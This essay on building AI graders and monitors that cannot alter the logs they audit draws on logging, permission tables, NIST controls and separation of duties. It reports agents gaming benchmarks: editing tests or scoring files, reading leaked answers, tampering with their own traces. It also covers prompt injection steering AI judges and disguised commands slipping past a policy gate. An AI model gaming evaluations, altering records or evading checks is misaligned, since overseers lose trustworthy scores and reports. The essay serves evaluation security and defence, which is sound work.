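# Designing AI verifiers that cannot alter the records they audit

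## Who writes, stores and judges the record of an AI system's work

An AI verifier is a program or AI model that judges what another AI system did. It works mainly from a stored record of the system's messages, its tool calls (the commands and requests it sent to other software), their outputs, and the files it changed. Developers use verifiers to score new models, to produce the rewards that train them, and to monitor AI systems working on real tasks. People then act on the verdicts, mostly without opening the records, which are too numerous and too long to read. If a verdict looks wrong, the record is usually the only thing anyone can check it against. That check is lost if the verifier can change the record, or if anyone else can change it without leaving a trace.

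In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Rein (2026) recommends treating the systems that record and display AI activity as "security-critical infrastructure". This would mean giving the logging code and the log viewer the same care that a company gives its login system or payment records. Ordinary evaluation practice falls well short of this.

### The parties, in one example

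A company that has built a coding agent, an AI system that writes and repairs software, might test it on 500 tasks before deciding whether to release it. In task 137, the agent has to fix a login page that admits anyone who leaves the password field empty, a fault taken from a worked example in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic. Software around the agent logs each run. A second AI model, the grader, reads the 500 logs and marks each one pass or fail. Each log is worth 0.2 percentage points of the final score, so altering ten logs could move the score by two points, which may well be the gap between this agent and the previous one.

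The harness is the software around the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The harness starts a list of messages with the standing instructions and the user's request, then sends the list to the model. If the model's reply contains a tool call, such as a command to open a file, the harness extracts the call, runs it, appends the result to the list and sends the longer list back. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a step limit. For models that developers access through its own interface, Anthropic defines the transcript as this list of messages at the end of the run.

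The harness writes the record, but the model supplies much of the text in it. If the log of task 137 contains the sentence "all tests pass", that proves only that the model wrote it. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, count the model's contribution as a reason to doubt logs. They add that removing the agent's commentary only partly solves the problem, because the agent also chose the tool calls that remain.

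The record may be stored in an ordinary folder. By default, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its evaluation toolkit Inspect writes logs to a subfolder of the user's working directory. Permissions determine who can reach that folder. A permission is a rule by which the operating system or storage service lets an account read, write or delete a file. A program proves which account it is acting for with a credential, which is a password, key or token, and anyone who obtains a copy gets the account's permissions too. If the company runs everything under one account on one machine, the agent can edit its own log. The company can instead run the agent in a container, a walled-off workspace on a computer with its own files and running programs. Software inside a container can normally reach only the folders that the operator has connected to it, so the agent has no direct way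 to edit its log if the log folder isn't connected.

A cryptographic hash makes it possible to check later whether a file has changed. It is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string, called its fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. Comparing a file's current fingerprint with an earlier one is reliable only if whoever changed the file could not also replace the earlier fingerprint. Stronger designs therefore link fingerprints into hash chains and leave copies with outsiders.

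Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source assistants that users run on their own machines. In all four, the code that controls access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text-processing code is already past the file controls. They excluded coding agents from the study, reasoning that these run in more tightly controlled environments. The company's agent may therefore be better protected, but that would need to be checked.

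### Monitors, graders and those they answer to

A monitor is a verifier that works while the agent is running and can raise an alarm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them, so that the other agent can be stopped before it causes harm. The company will want a monitor once customers use its agent. Because the harness is still writing the record while the monitor reads it, there is no finished file to fingerprint first.

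A grader scores a run after it ends. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. Code-based graders run fixed checks, such as the test for task 137, which submits an empty password and passes if the login is refused. They are fast and reproducible but may fail a valid solution that their author did not foresee. Model-based graders apply a written rubric and can handle open-ended work, but their answers vary between runs and need calibrating against human judgment. Human graders are slow and expensive, but they are the standard for the other two. Any of the three may examine the transcript or the outcome, which is the state the agent left behind. The transcript and the outcome can disagree, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation.

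You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, draw a further line, between judges that only read what they receive and judges that go looking. A passive judge is a function,

ŷ = J(x, C),

where x is the item to judge, C is the context that comes with it and ŷ is the verdict. An agentic judge works in rounds. At step t it takes an action aₜ, such as rereading a file or running some code, gets back an observation oₜ = Ω(aₜ), updates its notes, and at the end draws the verdict from the notes. The attraction is obvious, because the fact that decides a case is often missing from the log. But the formula has no term for what aₜ does to the thing under examination, and with live software that effect can be considerable.

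The operator is the organisation that runs the agent, the storage and usually the verifier. In the example, the operator is the company, which controls every credential and would like a high score. An outside auditor should not share that interest but can still lack independence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an auditor's independence by who appoints the auditor, what the auditor shares with the audited party, and where the evidence comes from. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets a grade of zero if it runs the company's own model on the company's self-reported logs. Part of the reason is that the company could have altered its logs, and "altered evidence supports any narrative". Sharing a data connection also weakens the audit. If the company's log viewer cuts off long logs, an auditor using the same viewer will miss the endings too.

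### How a verifier alters its own evidence

Evaluations have corrupted their own results in practice, and some verifiers change the evidence by design. Inspect stores scores inside the log file. AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that when a user scores an existing log, the tool by default creates a new file with "-scored" in its name, but an overwrite option puts the scores into the original instead. A user who scores a log a second time can also keep both sets of scores, which is the default, or replace the old ones and lose them. These defaults are careful, but any script that can use the overwrite option must have permission to write to the original evidence.

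Harbor, another framework for testing agents, copies a task's tests into the container, runs them against the files in the agent's workspace and writes the score to a log folder. (It also offers a separate sandbox for the verifier, which Harbor describes as an additional security boundary.) A test script that runs on the agent's own files may also change them. Suppose the company's script restores the original test files before running them, so that an agent can't gain by weakening a test. The score for task 137 is then fair, but the script has erased the evidence that the agent tampered with a test.

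Other damage is accidental. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge for agents that operate desktop, phone and web applications. When screenshots do not settle whether the agent succeeded, the judge sends a helper model, the Probe, to click through the live application. Clicking changes the application, so each new probe starts from the state the last one left. Re-running the agent may not reproduce the same final state, so in training the judge gets a single attempt per run. To protect their own measurements, the researchers recorded the true outcome before the Probe touched anything, and gave each trial its own re-run environment when comparing verifiers. However, only an instruction keeps the Probe from finishing or repairing the agent's work. The instruction makes a stray edit less likely, but the Probe can still make one. If a grader tests the repair in task 137 by logging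 in, the application records a new session and a new last-login time, which the next grader may mistake for the agent's doing.

Text in the evidence can also steer a judge that is a language model. The model reads both evidence and instructions as text, so a passage in the evidence can act as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. You et al. list this among the risks of giving judges tools, along with tool misuse and unintended side effects, and conclude that a judge's permissions need limits. Setia et al. measured a milder, related effect. They had an agent carry out the same harmful commands, with the same effect on the files, and changed only the wording of the task. A judge that read the log recognised the harm in four of six runs, but in only one of six when the task also included a preamble presenting the work as authorised. With so few runs, the drop could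 be chance (p = 0.24). A second judge, which inspected the resulting files and never saw the log, recognised the harm in all six runs under both wordings.

In that experiment, the words affected only a verdict. A grader with write permission could also be persuaded to change the record. For example, the code for task 137 might contain a comment with a request to correct a supposed error in an earlier log entry, and the grader might make the change. Better training may make the grader harder to persuade, but removing write permission prevents the edit even if the grader is persuaded.

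The results of Setia and colleagues suggest that a verifier can look for evidence beyond what it is handed without being able to change anything, since their file-inspecting judge searched actively with read-only tools. In two test environments, flagging a run whenever either judge reported harm caught 94% of the confirmed harms, against 53% for the log-reading judge alone. But the file-inspecting judge also raised more false alarms on a third benchmark, flagging 14 of 86 harmless runs, while the log-reading judge flagged 6. Some checks do need to change things as they run, and those can run on a copy.

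### Four requirements

A sound design has to meet four requirements.

1. **The verifier cannot write to the record.** It lacks the permission, or holds only a capability (an unforgeable reference carrying specific rights) that covers reading. An instruction to leave the record alone does not count.
2. **Nobody can rewrite the record unseen.** This covers the agent, the operator's staff and anyone who steals a credential.
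3. **The record is complete and true.** Everything that happened is in it, and what it contains did happen.
4. **The verdict is kept apart from the record.** Scores and reasons have their own place, and point to the evidence without becoming part of it.

Trustworthy logging requires more than a grader that cannot alter the record, because someone else may still be able to alter it. Suppose a company gives its grader read-only access to the logs. The evening before grading, an engineer with administrator access deletes the passage in which the agent switches off a failing test. The grader passes the run, and its verdict is unreliable even though it altered nothing, because the evidence was removed before it read the log.

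Even if the company moves the logs to storage that refuses all changes, and every fingerprint matches from then on, the logs can still be incomplete. The harness cuts off any tool output after 10,000 characters, and in task 137 the error message came later than that. The agent may also have started a background script whose actions never passed through the harness. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) calls for two kinds of evidence when an organisation claims that its logs are "complete and tamper-proof". The evidence against tampering consists of signatures and a chain that an examiner can check against keys and a checkpoint held by another party. The evidence for completeness is a comparison with a record that the agent does not write, though this cannot show whether the logs are missing events that no second record covers.

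The reverse also happens, and the second requirement holds while the first fails. For example, the harness may capture everything and an independent account of the run may agree with it, but then somebody runs the grader with the overwrite option on. If the company kept fingerprints of the file out of the grader's reach, it will find out that the file changed, but it can't use them to recover the original.

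Verdicts should be kept separate from the evidence so that a later grader can judge it afresh. Suppose that a grader has no write access and hands its verdict to the harness, which adds it to the end of an append-only log, one that accepts additions but no changes. No old entry has changed, and every entry is true. A month later, the company brings in a different model to check the first grader's work. When that model opens the log of task 137, it finds a pass and three paragraphs of reasons after the evidence, which could influence its own verdict.

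## Cases in which evaluations corrupted their own results

In the failures that researchers have documented since 2025, the evidence was often spoiled before the grader scored it, because the agent had access to things it should not have had, such as the scoring files or the answers. The verifier itself seldom damaged the record. Most of the cases come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with their own scoring programs. Outsiders can read a public benchmark's code, so its faults tend to be found sooner than those in a company's private tests.

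### The agent and the scorer share an environment

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks, tests whether an agent can repair real faults in open-source software. The benchmark applies the agent's changes in a container and runs the project's tests in that same container. Before the tests run, it restores the known test files but leaves any new files the agent has added, which can change how the testing program reports its results. Because the score depends entirely on that report, an agent can get a near-perfect score without repairing the faults.

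Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, demonstrated this and then looked for similar faults elsewhere. They reviewed past incidents, sorted the causes into eight classes and built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and scores, noting each place where something the tested agent produces reaches the scorer. It then searches the code for each class of flaw and lists the affected tasks. Finally, it builds and runs an exploit, then refines it to raise the score. The exploit must start the benchmark the official way, without changing its code beforehand, and use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal run. The researchers targeted a high score because a reported flaw is hard to verify, while a high score from an agent that has solved nothing is easy to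 check.

The table lists the eight classes, with the benchmarks on which each was a main flaw behind the exploit. Some benchmarks had two.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Agent and scorer use the same environment, so the agent's changes reach the scorer | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution, in a local file or online | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
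| Remote code execution | The scorer runs text from the agent as if it were program code | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Prompt injection of an AI judge | The agent's output enters the judge's prompt and can steer the verdict | None |
| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts any answer that contains the right word | WebArena |
| Gaps in scoring logic | The scorer skips a check or gives points without one | MLE-Bench |
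| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer relies on results or logs that the agent could have written | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| Excessive permissions | The agent holds rights that the task does not need | None |

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in the ten benchmarks, which contain about 8,600 tasks in total. On nine of them, its exploits reached near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, the exploit worked only on the database questions, which make up 300 of the 903 tasks. The number of flaws is a poor measure of the danger, because most flaws affect either one task or the whole benchmark. BenchJack found fewer isolation failures than gaps in scoring logic, but a single isolation failure could make every task exploitable.

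In FrontierSWE, a set of 17 long programming tasks, the agent and the scorer run in turn in the same sandbox. The agent can write to the folder from which the evaluation software later reads the score, so it could set its own score. BenchJack's exploit got full marks on all 17 tasks.

These results show what a determined search for loopholes can achieve, but not how often ordinary agents use them, so they are no reason to discount any particular published score. Ordinary agents do sometimes try to use them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports, in the *Background* to a review of its own tests, that METR saw models change tests or scoring code to raise their scores, often successfully. CAISI itself found five models that had edited test files on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o4-mini did so most often, with eight edits. None of the models gained anything,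 because the benchmark restores those files before scoring. CAISI could still find the edits because the transcripts showed them.

Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again on the repaired version. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and only four of the repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. The researchers then put those four benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro) through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of hackable tasks, which had been about a third on AgentBench and near 100% on the other three, fell to zero on WebArena and OSWorld and to under 10% on the other two.

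The researchers attribute this result to the four benchmarks' sound original designs, which had strong isolation and strict handling of the agent's output. Where the agent and scorer run in the same process, they argue, the flaws are "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". This explanation fits imperfectly, since they had also listed isolation failure as a main flaw of SWE-bench Pro. A hack rate of zero also means only that BenchJack found no more exploits, and a different attacker might find some. Still, the failed repairs are good evidence that a shared environment is hard to make safe by fixing one loophole at a time, so moving the scorer out of it is the more lasting repair.

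### Answers within the agent's reach

Moving the scorer elsewhere doesn't stop an agent from finding the answers itself. CAISI looked for such cases by running an AI tool over its stored evaluation logs, and people checked each successful case the tool flagged. In their overview of the review, Hamin and Edelman say a model has cheated if it solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluators built it. The model need not have known that it was breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way. The shares of cheating they report are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed cases.

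| Benchmark | What the agents did | Cases found | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Found published solutions online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a later version of the software, already repaired | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Disabled a check or wrote code to suit the tests | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version, 15 tasks | Caused the required effect, such as a crashed server, without using the specified vulnerability | Several, across five models | 4.8% |

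On Cybench, an agent has to find a secret string by breaking into a system or examining files. The puzzles come from past competitions whose participants had posted their solutions online, and the agents had internet access. CAISI also found one secret string in a configuration file the agents could open. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the software packages they needed, but this also let them reach the current version of the code, in which the bug they were asked to fix had already been repaired.

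The agents in the CVE-Bench cases did not need a leaked answer, because the scorer checked only the state of the target server and could not distinguish between different ways of crashing it. CAISI found by far the most cheating on this benchmark. The five o4-mini cases on SWE-bench Verified did not depend on leaked answers either, since the model's changes passed the tests without really fixing the code.

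The small shares CAISI found may not carry over to other models or set-ups. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by reading the project's stored history, which contained the fixes. CAISI searched its own logs for the same behaviour and found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes in some histories, but never at the official solution to its task.

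CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the repairs, which depend on what agents legitimately need. Coding tests now run fully offline. In cybersecurity tests, agents may install packages and visit a short list of approved sites, because human specialists look things up too and a complete block could understate what a model can do in practice. CAISI recommends removing leaked files and protecting those used in scoring. It also rewrote unclear instructions. The old Cybench prompt did not prohibit looking up solutions. The new CVE-Bench prompt warns that crashing the server by other means will count as a failure, a rule that reviewers or an AI judge must enforce.

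CAISI noticed from other evaluators' published transcripts that those evaluators ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access. The benchmark's documentation had not stated a clear preference on internet access. Two organisations could therefore publish scores for the same model on the same benchmark after giving the model quite different access to the answers.

Even carefully set file permissions cannot keep some answers from an agent. MLE-Bench, which takes its tasks from past machine-learning competitions, keeps its answers in a restricted folder, but Wang and colleagues found that an agent with internet access could work out most of them from public data. NetArena's public code repository contains the answers to 5,000 questions. A model may also have learned answers in training. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard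 web searches. The model had no access to the web or to files, yet it answered up to 28% of the questions correctly. They attributed this to the model's broad knowledge, which no change to the harness can remove.

Pang and colleagues also measured how far leaked answers raise scores. They checked runs from five search agents built on openly available models for cases in which the agent had sought benchmark material. A run counted only if its searches or page requests matched a list of suspicious patterns and an AI judge confirmed that the content returned closely matched the question. Between 2.1% and 11.2% of runs qualified. The researchers then filtered web pages, restricted access to files, and compared the scores.

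Two of the agents, Agents-A1 and Apodex-mini, show how much the effect can vary. Agents-A1 leaked in 11.2% of its runs. Its accuracy on those tasks fell from 91.6% to 46.5% once the leaks were closed, and its overall score fell by 5.1 points. Apodex-mini leaked in 3.3% of its runs, but its accuracy on those tasks fell only from 81.0% to 76.2%, and its overall score barely moved. The error in the overall score is

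Δ = ℓ × (a₁ − a₂),

where ℓ is the share of runs that leaked, a₁ is the accuracy on those tasks with the leak open and a₂ is the accuracy on the same tasks with it closed. For Agents-A1 this gives 0.112 × 45.1, or about 5.1 points. For Apodex-mini it gives 0.033 × 4.8, or less than 0.2.

Counting leaks is not enough to correct a score, because an agent may find the answer to a task it would have solved anyway. The evaluator can only learn how often this happens by closing the leak and running those tasks again. However, the filters used to close the leak can also block useful pages. Those in *Glasseek* block GitHub repositories, so part of the drop in scores may come from the loss of legitimate information.

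### The harness hands over the answer

A harness can also leak the answer in the text it sends to the agent. The person who writes a task usually writes its answer key too, often in the same file, and the harness builds the agent's instructions from that file. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) describes two such leaks in its own experiment, which tested whether agents recover from errors better when the error messages carry more structured information. The ordinary messages, meant as the weaker condition, contained the literal correction. The researchers removed it, but the difference between the conditions still did not widen. They then discovered that a script was copying each task's success criteria, word for word, into the agent's instructions.

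The leak raised the scores of agents in the weaker condition, which hid the difference the experiment was meant to measure. The researchers now run a script that takes the correct values from the answer-checking code and searches for them in every field the model can see. If it finds one, the automated build fails.

Such leaks also turn up on public leaderboards. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine set-ups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a ranking of AI agents. For each set-up, they rated three routes by which answers could have reached the agent, which were the model's training, a lookup during the run, and the harness. They rated a route closed only on complete evidence, and none of the 27 ratings met that standard.

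There were fewer confirmed cases, and all concerned the harness or the software around it. Yang and colleagues confirmed leaks in the current versions of AssistantBench, SciCode and TAU-bench Airline, and in an earlier version of USACO, but they do not claim that these leaks raised any scores. The two researchers who rated the nine set-ups worked separately and agreed on whether an incident had occurred in only four. One of them then proposed how to settle each disagreement, and the other accepted all but one proposal. The four confirmed cases are therefore best read as considered judgments. The researchers had enough evidence to report no incident in only one of the other five set-ups, so most of those remain unresolved.

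A task description can contain some of the answer for ordinary reasons. Yang and colleagues found that 63 of 199 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified (32%) named a file that the repair would change. The rate was similar for bug reports from the same projects that are not in the benchmark (57 of 199, or 29%), which suggests that the file names are not a leak. People who report bugs often name the file, and a realistic test should probably keep that information.

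Automatic searches for leaked answers can also raise false alarms and miss real leaks. Before any scored run, *AppSci-Bench* (2026) scans the files an agent can see, its exchanges with the model and the event log for signs of a leak. The developers set the scan to flag too much rather than too little. Across seven tasks it produced 348 hits, and a person who read each one in context found no real leak. Many agents had used the phrase "ground truth" about their own test cases. A search for exact text also misses reworded answers, so a clean result does not rule out a leak. A scan is still worth running because it takes little effort.

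### Searches that leave lasting pages

An evaluation can also contaminate later runs. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require searching the web, and developers run the same questions many times. Some commercial websites automatically turn each search query into a permanent page that search engines can find. If an agent searches such a site, another agent working on the same question later may find the first agent's query, so the runs are not as independent as they are supposed to be.

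*Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a commentary on Anthropic's account of the problem, compares this to ants following scent trails left by other ants. Even without answers, the pages may preserve an earlier agent's guesses or the way it broke the question into parts. Agents given the same question tend to search for similar things, so according to the commentary, the traces should cluster where later agents are likely to look and build up with each round of testing. One agent that found such pages recognised them as traces of earlier agents' searches and noted that they did not really match what it was looking for.

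The effect of these traces on scores is unknown. The commentary raises the question of whether agents that found them settled on the same lines of search more quickly, but Anthropic's account does not give enough detail to tell. According to the commentary, blocking particular addresses had not been sufficient. It suggests searching the relevant websites before a benchmark is released, to find out what is already there, and sending agents' searches through a closed environment that writes nothing to the public web.

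The errors that Anthropic measured on BrowseComp came from leaked answers, which are a separate problem. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, after a better method of detecting cheating had flagged more cases. The method flagged 11 unintended solutions (0.87% of the questions) with several agents working together and 3 (0.24%) with a single agent. More agents run more searches, so a higher rate would be plausible. However, the figures may not be directly comparable, because the card describes the three single-agent cases as ones that the earlier method had missed and does not say this of the 11 multi-agent cases.

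Anthropic also corrected the two scores differently. For the multi-agent system, it blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The system got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single agent, Anthropic marked all three answers wrong without a rerun, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. That score may be slightly too low, because the agent might have solved some of the three questions without the leaks. Marking all 11 multi-agent answers wrong would have lowered that system's score to about 85.9%.

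### Which faults read-only access would have prevented

Giving the verifier read-only access would have prevented few of these failures, because the verifier was rarely the party with too much access. It would have helped most where a scorer runs text supplied by the agent, as on NetArena and AgentBench. Such text runs with the scorer's permissions, so it cannot change the record if the scorer cannot. On AgentBench, however, a single malicious answer could also change the scorer's running program in memory and so alter the scoring of every later task. File permissions do not prevent this, but starting a new scorer for each task would stop the change from carrying over.

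Restricting the agent's write access would have prevented more of the corrupted results. Without write access to the tests, the scoring code or the folder that holds the score, the agent could not have written its own result on FrontierSWE. This only partly solves the problem on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must be able to create files to repair the software, so the scorer there needs its own environment.

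In the cases where answers leaked, the problem was that the agent could read them. Making an answer file read-only doesn't stop an agent from copying from it, so the file has to be stored where the agent can't open it. File permissions don't help when the harness includes the answer in the agent's instructions.

A grader's web searches can leave traces, just as its test logins do. If a grader searches the web to check an agent's claims, its queries may become lasting pages, as happened on BrowseComp, and those pages could contain passages from the record. Read-only access to the record does not prevent this, so the grader's web access needs its own limits.

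On CVE-Bench, the score was wrong because the scorer checked only whether the server was down, when it also needed to check how the agent had brought it down. The error did not require anything to be altered or leaked. The server really had crashed, and a perfectly preserved record would have shown that.

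## Dividing writing, storing, judging and deleting among separate parties

Most of the corrupted results came from an agent or a harness with more access than its job required. Businesses have long had the same problem with employees, and they usually address it with separation of duties, the rule that no one party can both take an action and approve or erase the record of it.

### From two keys to nine rules

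*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes a version of this rule among its design principles and calls it separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys. Once they do, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the lock, as quoted in Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005). A bank's safe-deposit box works this way. In the coding-agent test, deleting the log of task 137 could require approval from both the engineer who runs the storage and somebody outside the company, so that a thief with one password could not delete the log.

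In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney took the idea further. They argued that computer security had focused on the military's main concern, keeping secrets, and neglected that of businesses, keeping accurate accounts. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989) illustrates their model with a purchase. One person requests the goods, another places the order, another receives the delivery and another authorises payment, so a clerk would need accomplices to pay a friend for goods that never arrived.

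The table applies the parts of the Clark-Wilson model to the coding-agent test.

| Element | Meaning | In the coding-agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data item | Data that only approved programs may change | The log of task 137, its fingerprint and the stored verdict |
| Unconstrained data item | Input that nobody has checked | The model's replies and the output of its tools |
| Transformation procedure | A program that takes protected data from one valid state to another | The routine that adds an entry to the log, and the routine that saves a verdict |
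| Integrity verification procedure | A program that confirms the data are valid and changes nothing | A script that recomputes fingerprints and looks for gaps in the numbering of entries |
| Append-only log | Enough detail about every transformation to reconstruct it later | A list of which account added to or deleted which file, and when |
| User, program and data | Each permission names all three together | The harness's account may use the logging routine on the log of its own run |
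| Security officer | The only person who may change permissions, and who may not use the programs they cover | An engineer who assigns accounts but cannot run the agent or the grader |

A grader does not fit neatly into this model. Like a verification procedure, it reads the log, but it judges the agent's work rather than the condition of the log, and some program has to save its verdict. The simplest way to apply the model is to separate judging from saving. The grader gets read-only access, as a verification procedure does, and a small separate routine with no access to the log saves the verdict.

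One of the rules requires programs to validate input or reject it, so a purchasing system would refuse an order for minus three chairs. But a logging routine should still record a false statement from the agent, because the fact that the agent made it is evidence. The routine can check that the entry is complete and in the right format, and leave the verifier to judge whether it is true.

The Clark-Wilson model has nine rules. The computer enforces four of them, such as the rule that users reach protected data only through approved programs. People have to certify the other five, which include the rule that those programs work correctly. Clark and Wilson wanted the computer to enforce as much as possible because certification is much harder, according to NIST's workshop report. Likewise, a storage system can refuse every write a grader attempts, but people have to test the grader to find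 out whether it judges well.

### The current NIST controls

US federal agencies take their security requirements from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), and many companies use it too. Its control on separation of duties, AC-5, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that different people should hold, and to define access permissions that support this separation.

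The control AU-9, as reproduced in STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, requires organisations to protect audit information and logging tools from "unauthorized access, modification, and deletion", and to alert chosen staff when they detect any. Audit information includes records, log settings and audit reports, so in the example AU-9 would also cover the grader's verdicts and the setting that cuts off tool output after 10,000 characters. The latest release of the catalogue, from August 2025, did not add to or revise AC-5 or AU-9.

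AU-9 also has seven enhancements, which organisations can add to the basic control:

- write logs to hardware that accepts each item only once
- store logs on a physically different system from the one under audit
- protect logs and audit tools cryptographically
- let only some privileged users manage logging
- require two people to approve moving or deleting logs
- give chosen privileged users read-only access
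- keep logs on a machine with a different operating system.

Open Security Architecture, an online guide to the controls, lists separate systems, cryptography and the limit on who manages logging in NIST's standard set for high-impact systems. No standard set includes read-only access, so an organisation has to choose it. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Audit and Accountability (AU) Standard* (2025) includes it, along with approval by two people. NIST's reason for read-only access, reproduced in *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information*, is that privileged users could otherwise do damage such as "deleting audit records to cover up malicious activity". NIST had employees in mind, but an AI grader also works through an account, which the company can restrict in the same way.

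### Who may do what to the log

A company that applied these rules to its coding-agent test might set permissions on the stored logs of each run and keep verdicts in a separate store. A second writer, a process outside the harness, would keep its own account of each run.

| Party | Append | Read | Change | Delete | Set retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No | No | No | No | No |
| Harness | Own log only | No | No | No | No |
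| Second writer | Own log only | No | No | No | No |
| Storage administrator | No | No | No | After the retention date | Jointly with the auditor |
| Verifier | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside auditor | No | Yes | No | No | Jointly with the administrator |

**Append.** The harness and the second writer each add entries to their own log, so a reader knows where every entry came from. The harness records the agent's words, so the agent needs no access to the log. There is good reason to withhold it, because Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* that agents able to write to their own logs have altered them. An administrator or auditor with permission to append could invent an event. The verifier has nothing to append because its verdicts are stored elsewhere.

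Only the verifier and the outside auditor need to read the stored logs. The agent already receives the messages of its current run from the harness, and the logs of earlier runs might show it how other agents solved the same task. The harness can keep the current messages in memory. If it could also open old logs, an agent that gained control of it could read them too. A second writer that saw the harness's log might copy its mistakes, which would defeat the purpose of having a second writer. The administrator can move and back up encrypted logs without the key, and withholding the key also keeps any customer data in them private.

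None of the six jobs requires changing an old entry. If the agent, the harness or the second writer changed one, they would be altering the account of their own work. The verifier and the auditor would be altering the evidence for their own conclusions. The administrator has no part in the content. However, administrators can often give themselves permissions they are not supposed to have, so their "no" in the "Change" column depends on write-once storage, which blocks changes to an item before a set date.

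**Delete.** Logs take up space and may contain personal data, so somebody has to delete them eventually. The administrator is the best choice because that role has no stake in any particular score, but the administrator has to wait until the retention date. The agent and the two writers might want to erase evidence of their own failures. A verifier could delete a log that contradicted its verdict, and an auditor could delete one that it had misread.

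Under the table's arrangement, the administrator and the auditor **set the retention date** together before the test begins, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's lock with two keys. An administrator who could both choose the date and delete the logs might choose an early date and delete them as soon as it passed. The agent, the two writers and the verifier have no say, because an early date could help any of them hide a mistake. This arrangement gives the auditor a small part in running the company's systems, which auditors usually avoid. If that is a problem, another outsider, such as a records company, could take the auditor's place in setting the date.

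### What separation cost in one test

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built and tested a system with four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate, a program with fixed rules and not an AI model, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person. An executor runs approved actions, and an auditor reviews the ledger, an append-only list of decisions and executions. The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the ledger. Each approval covers the exact contents of one file and works only once. Jing added both restrictions after tests showed that a file could change between approval and execution, and that an old approval could be reused.

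The test set had 313 cases, of which 117 were workable attempts to get a dangerous command past the gate in disguise.

| Set-up | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

Separation helped a good deal, but nearly a third of the attempts still succeeded until the sandbox limited which folders a program could write to. Instructions alone did much worse. Jing told three AI models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, but they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations.

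The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran some of the attempts against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could be evaluated (7.6%) took effect, but they were not the five that the simulation had predicted. One deleted a file outside the agent's workspace, on a different disk volume, where the sandbox would have refused a write. The simulation was built on the assumption that a block on writing also blocked deleting. A company should therefore test the "change" and "delete" columns of its permission table separately.

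The stricter system also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox allowed writing in fewer folders than the gate did. Making both allow the same folders might let some of these tasks through.

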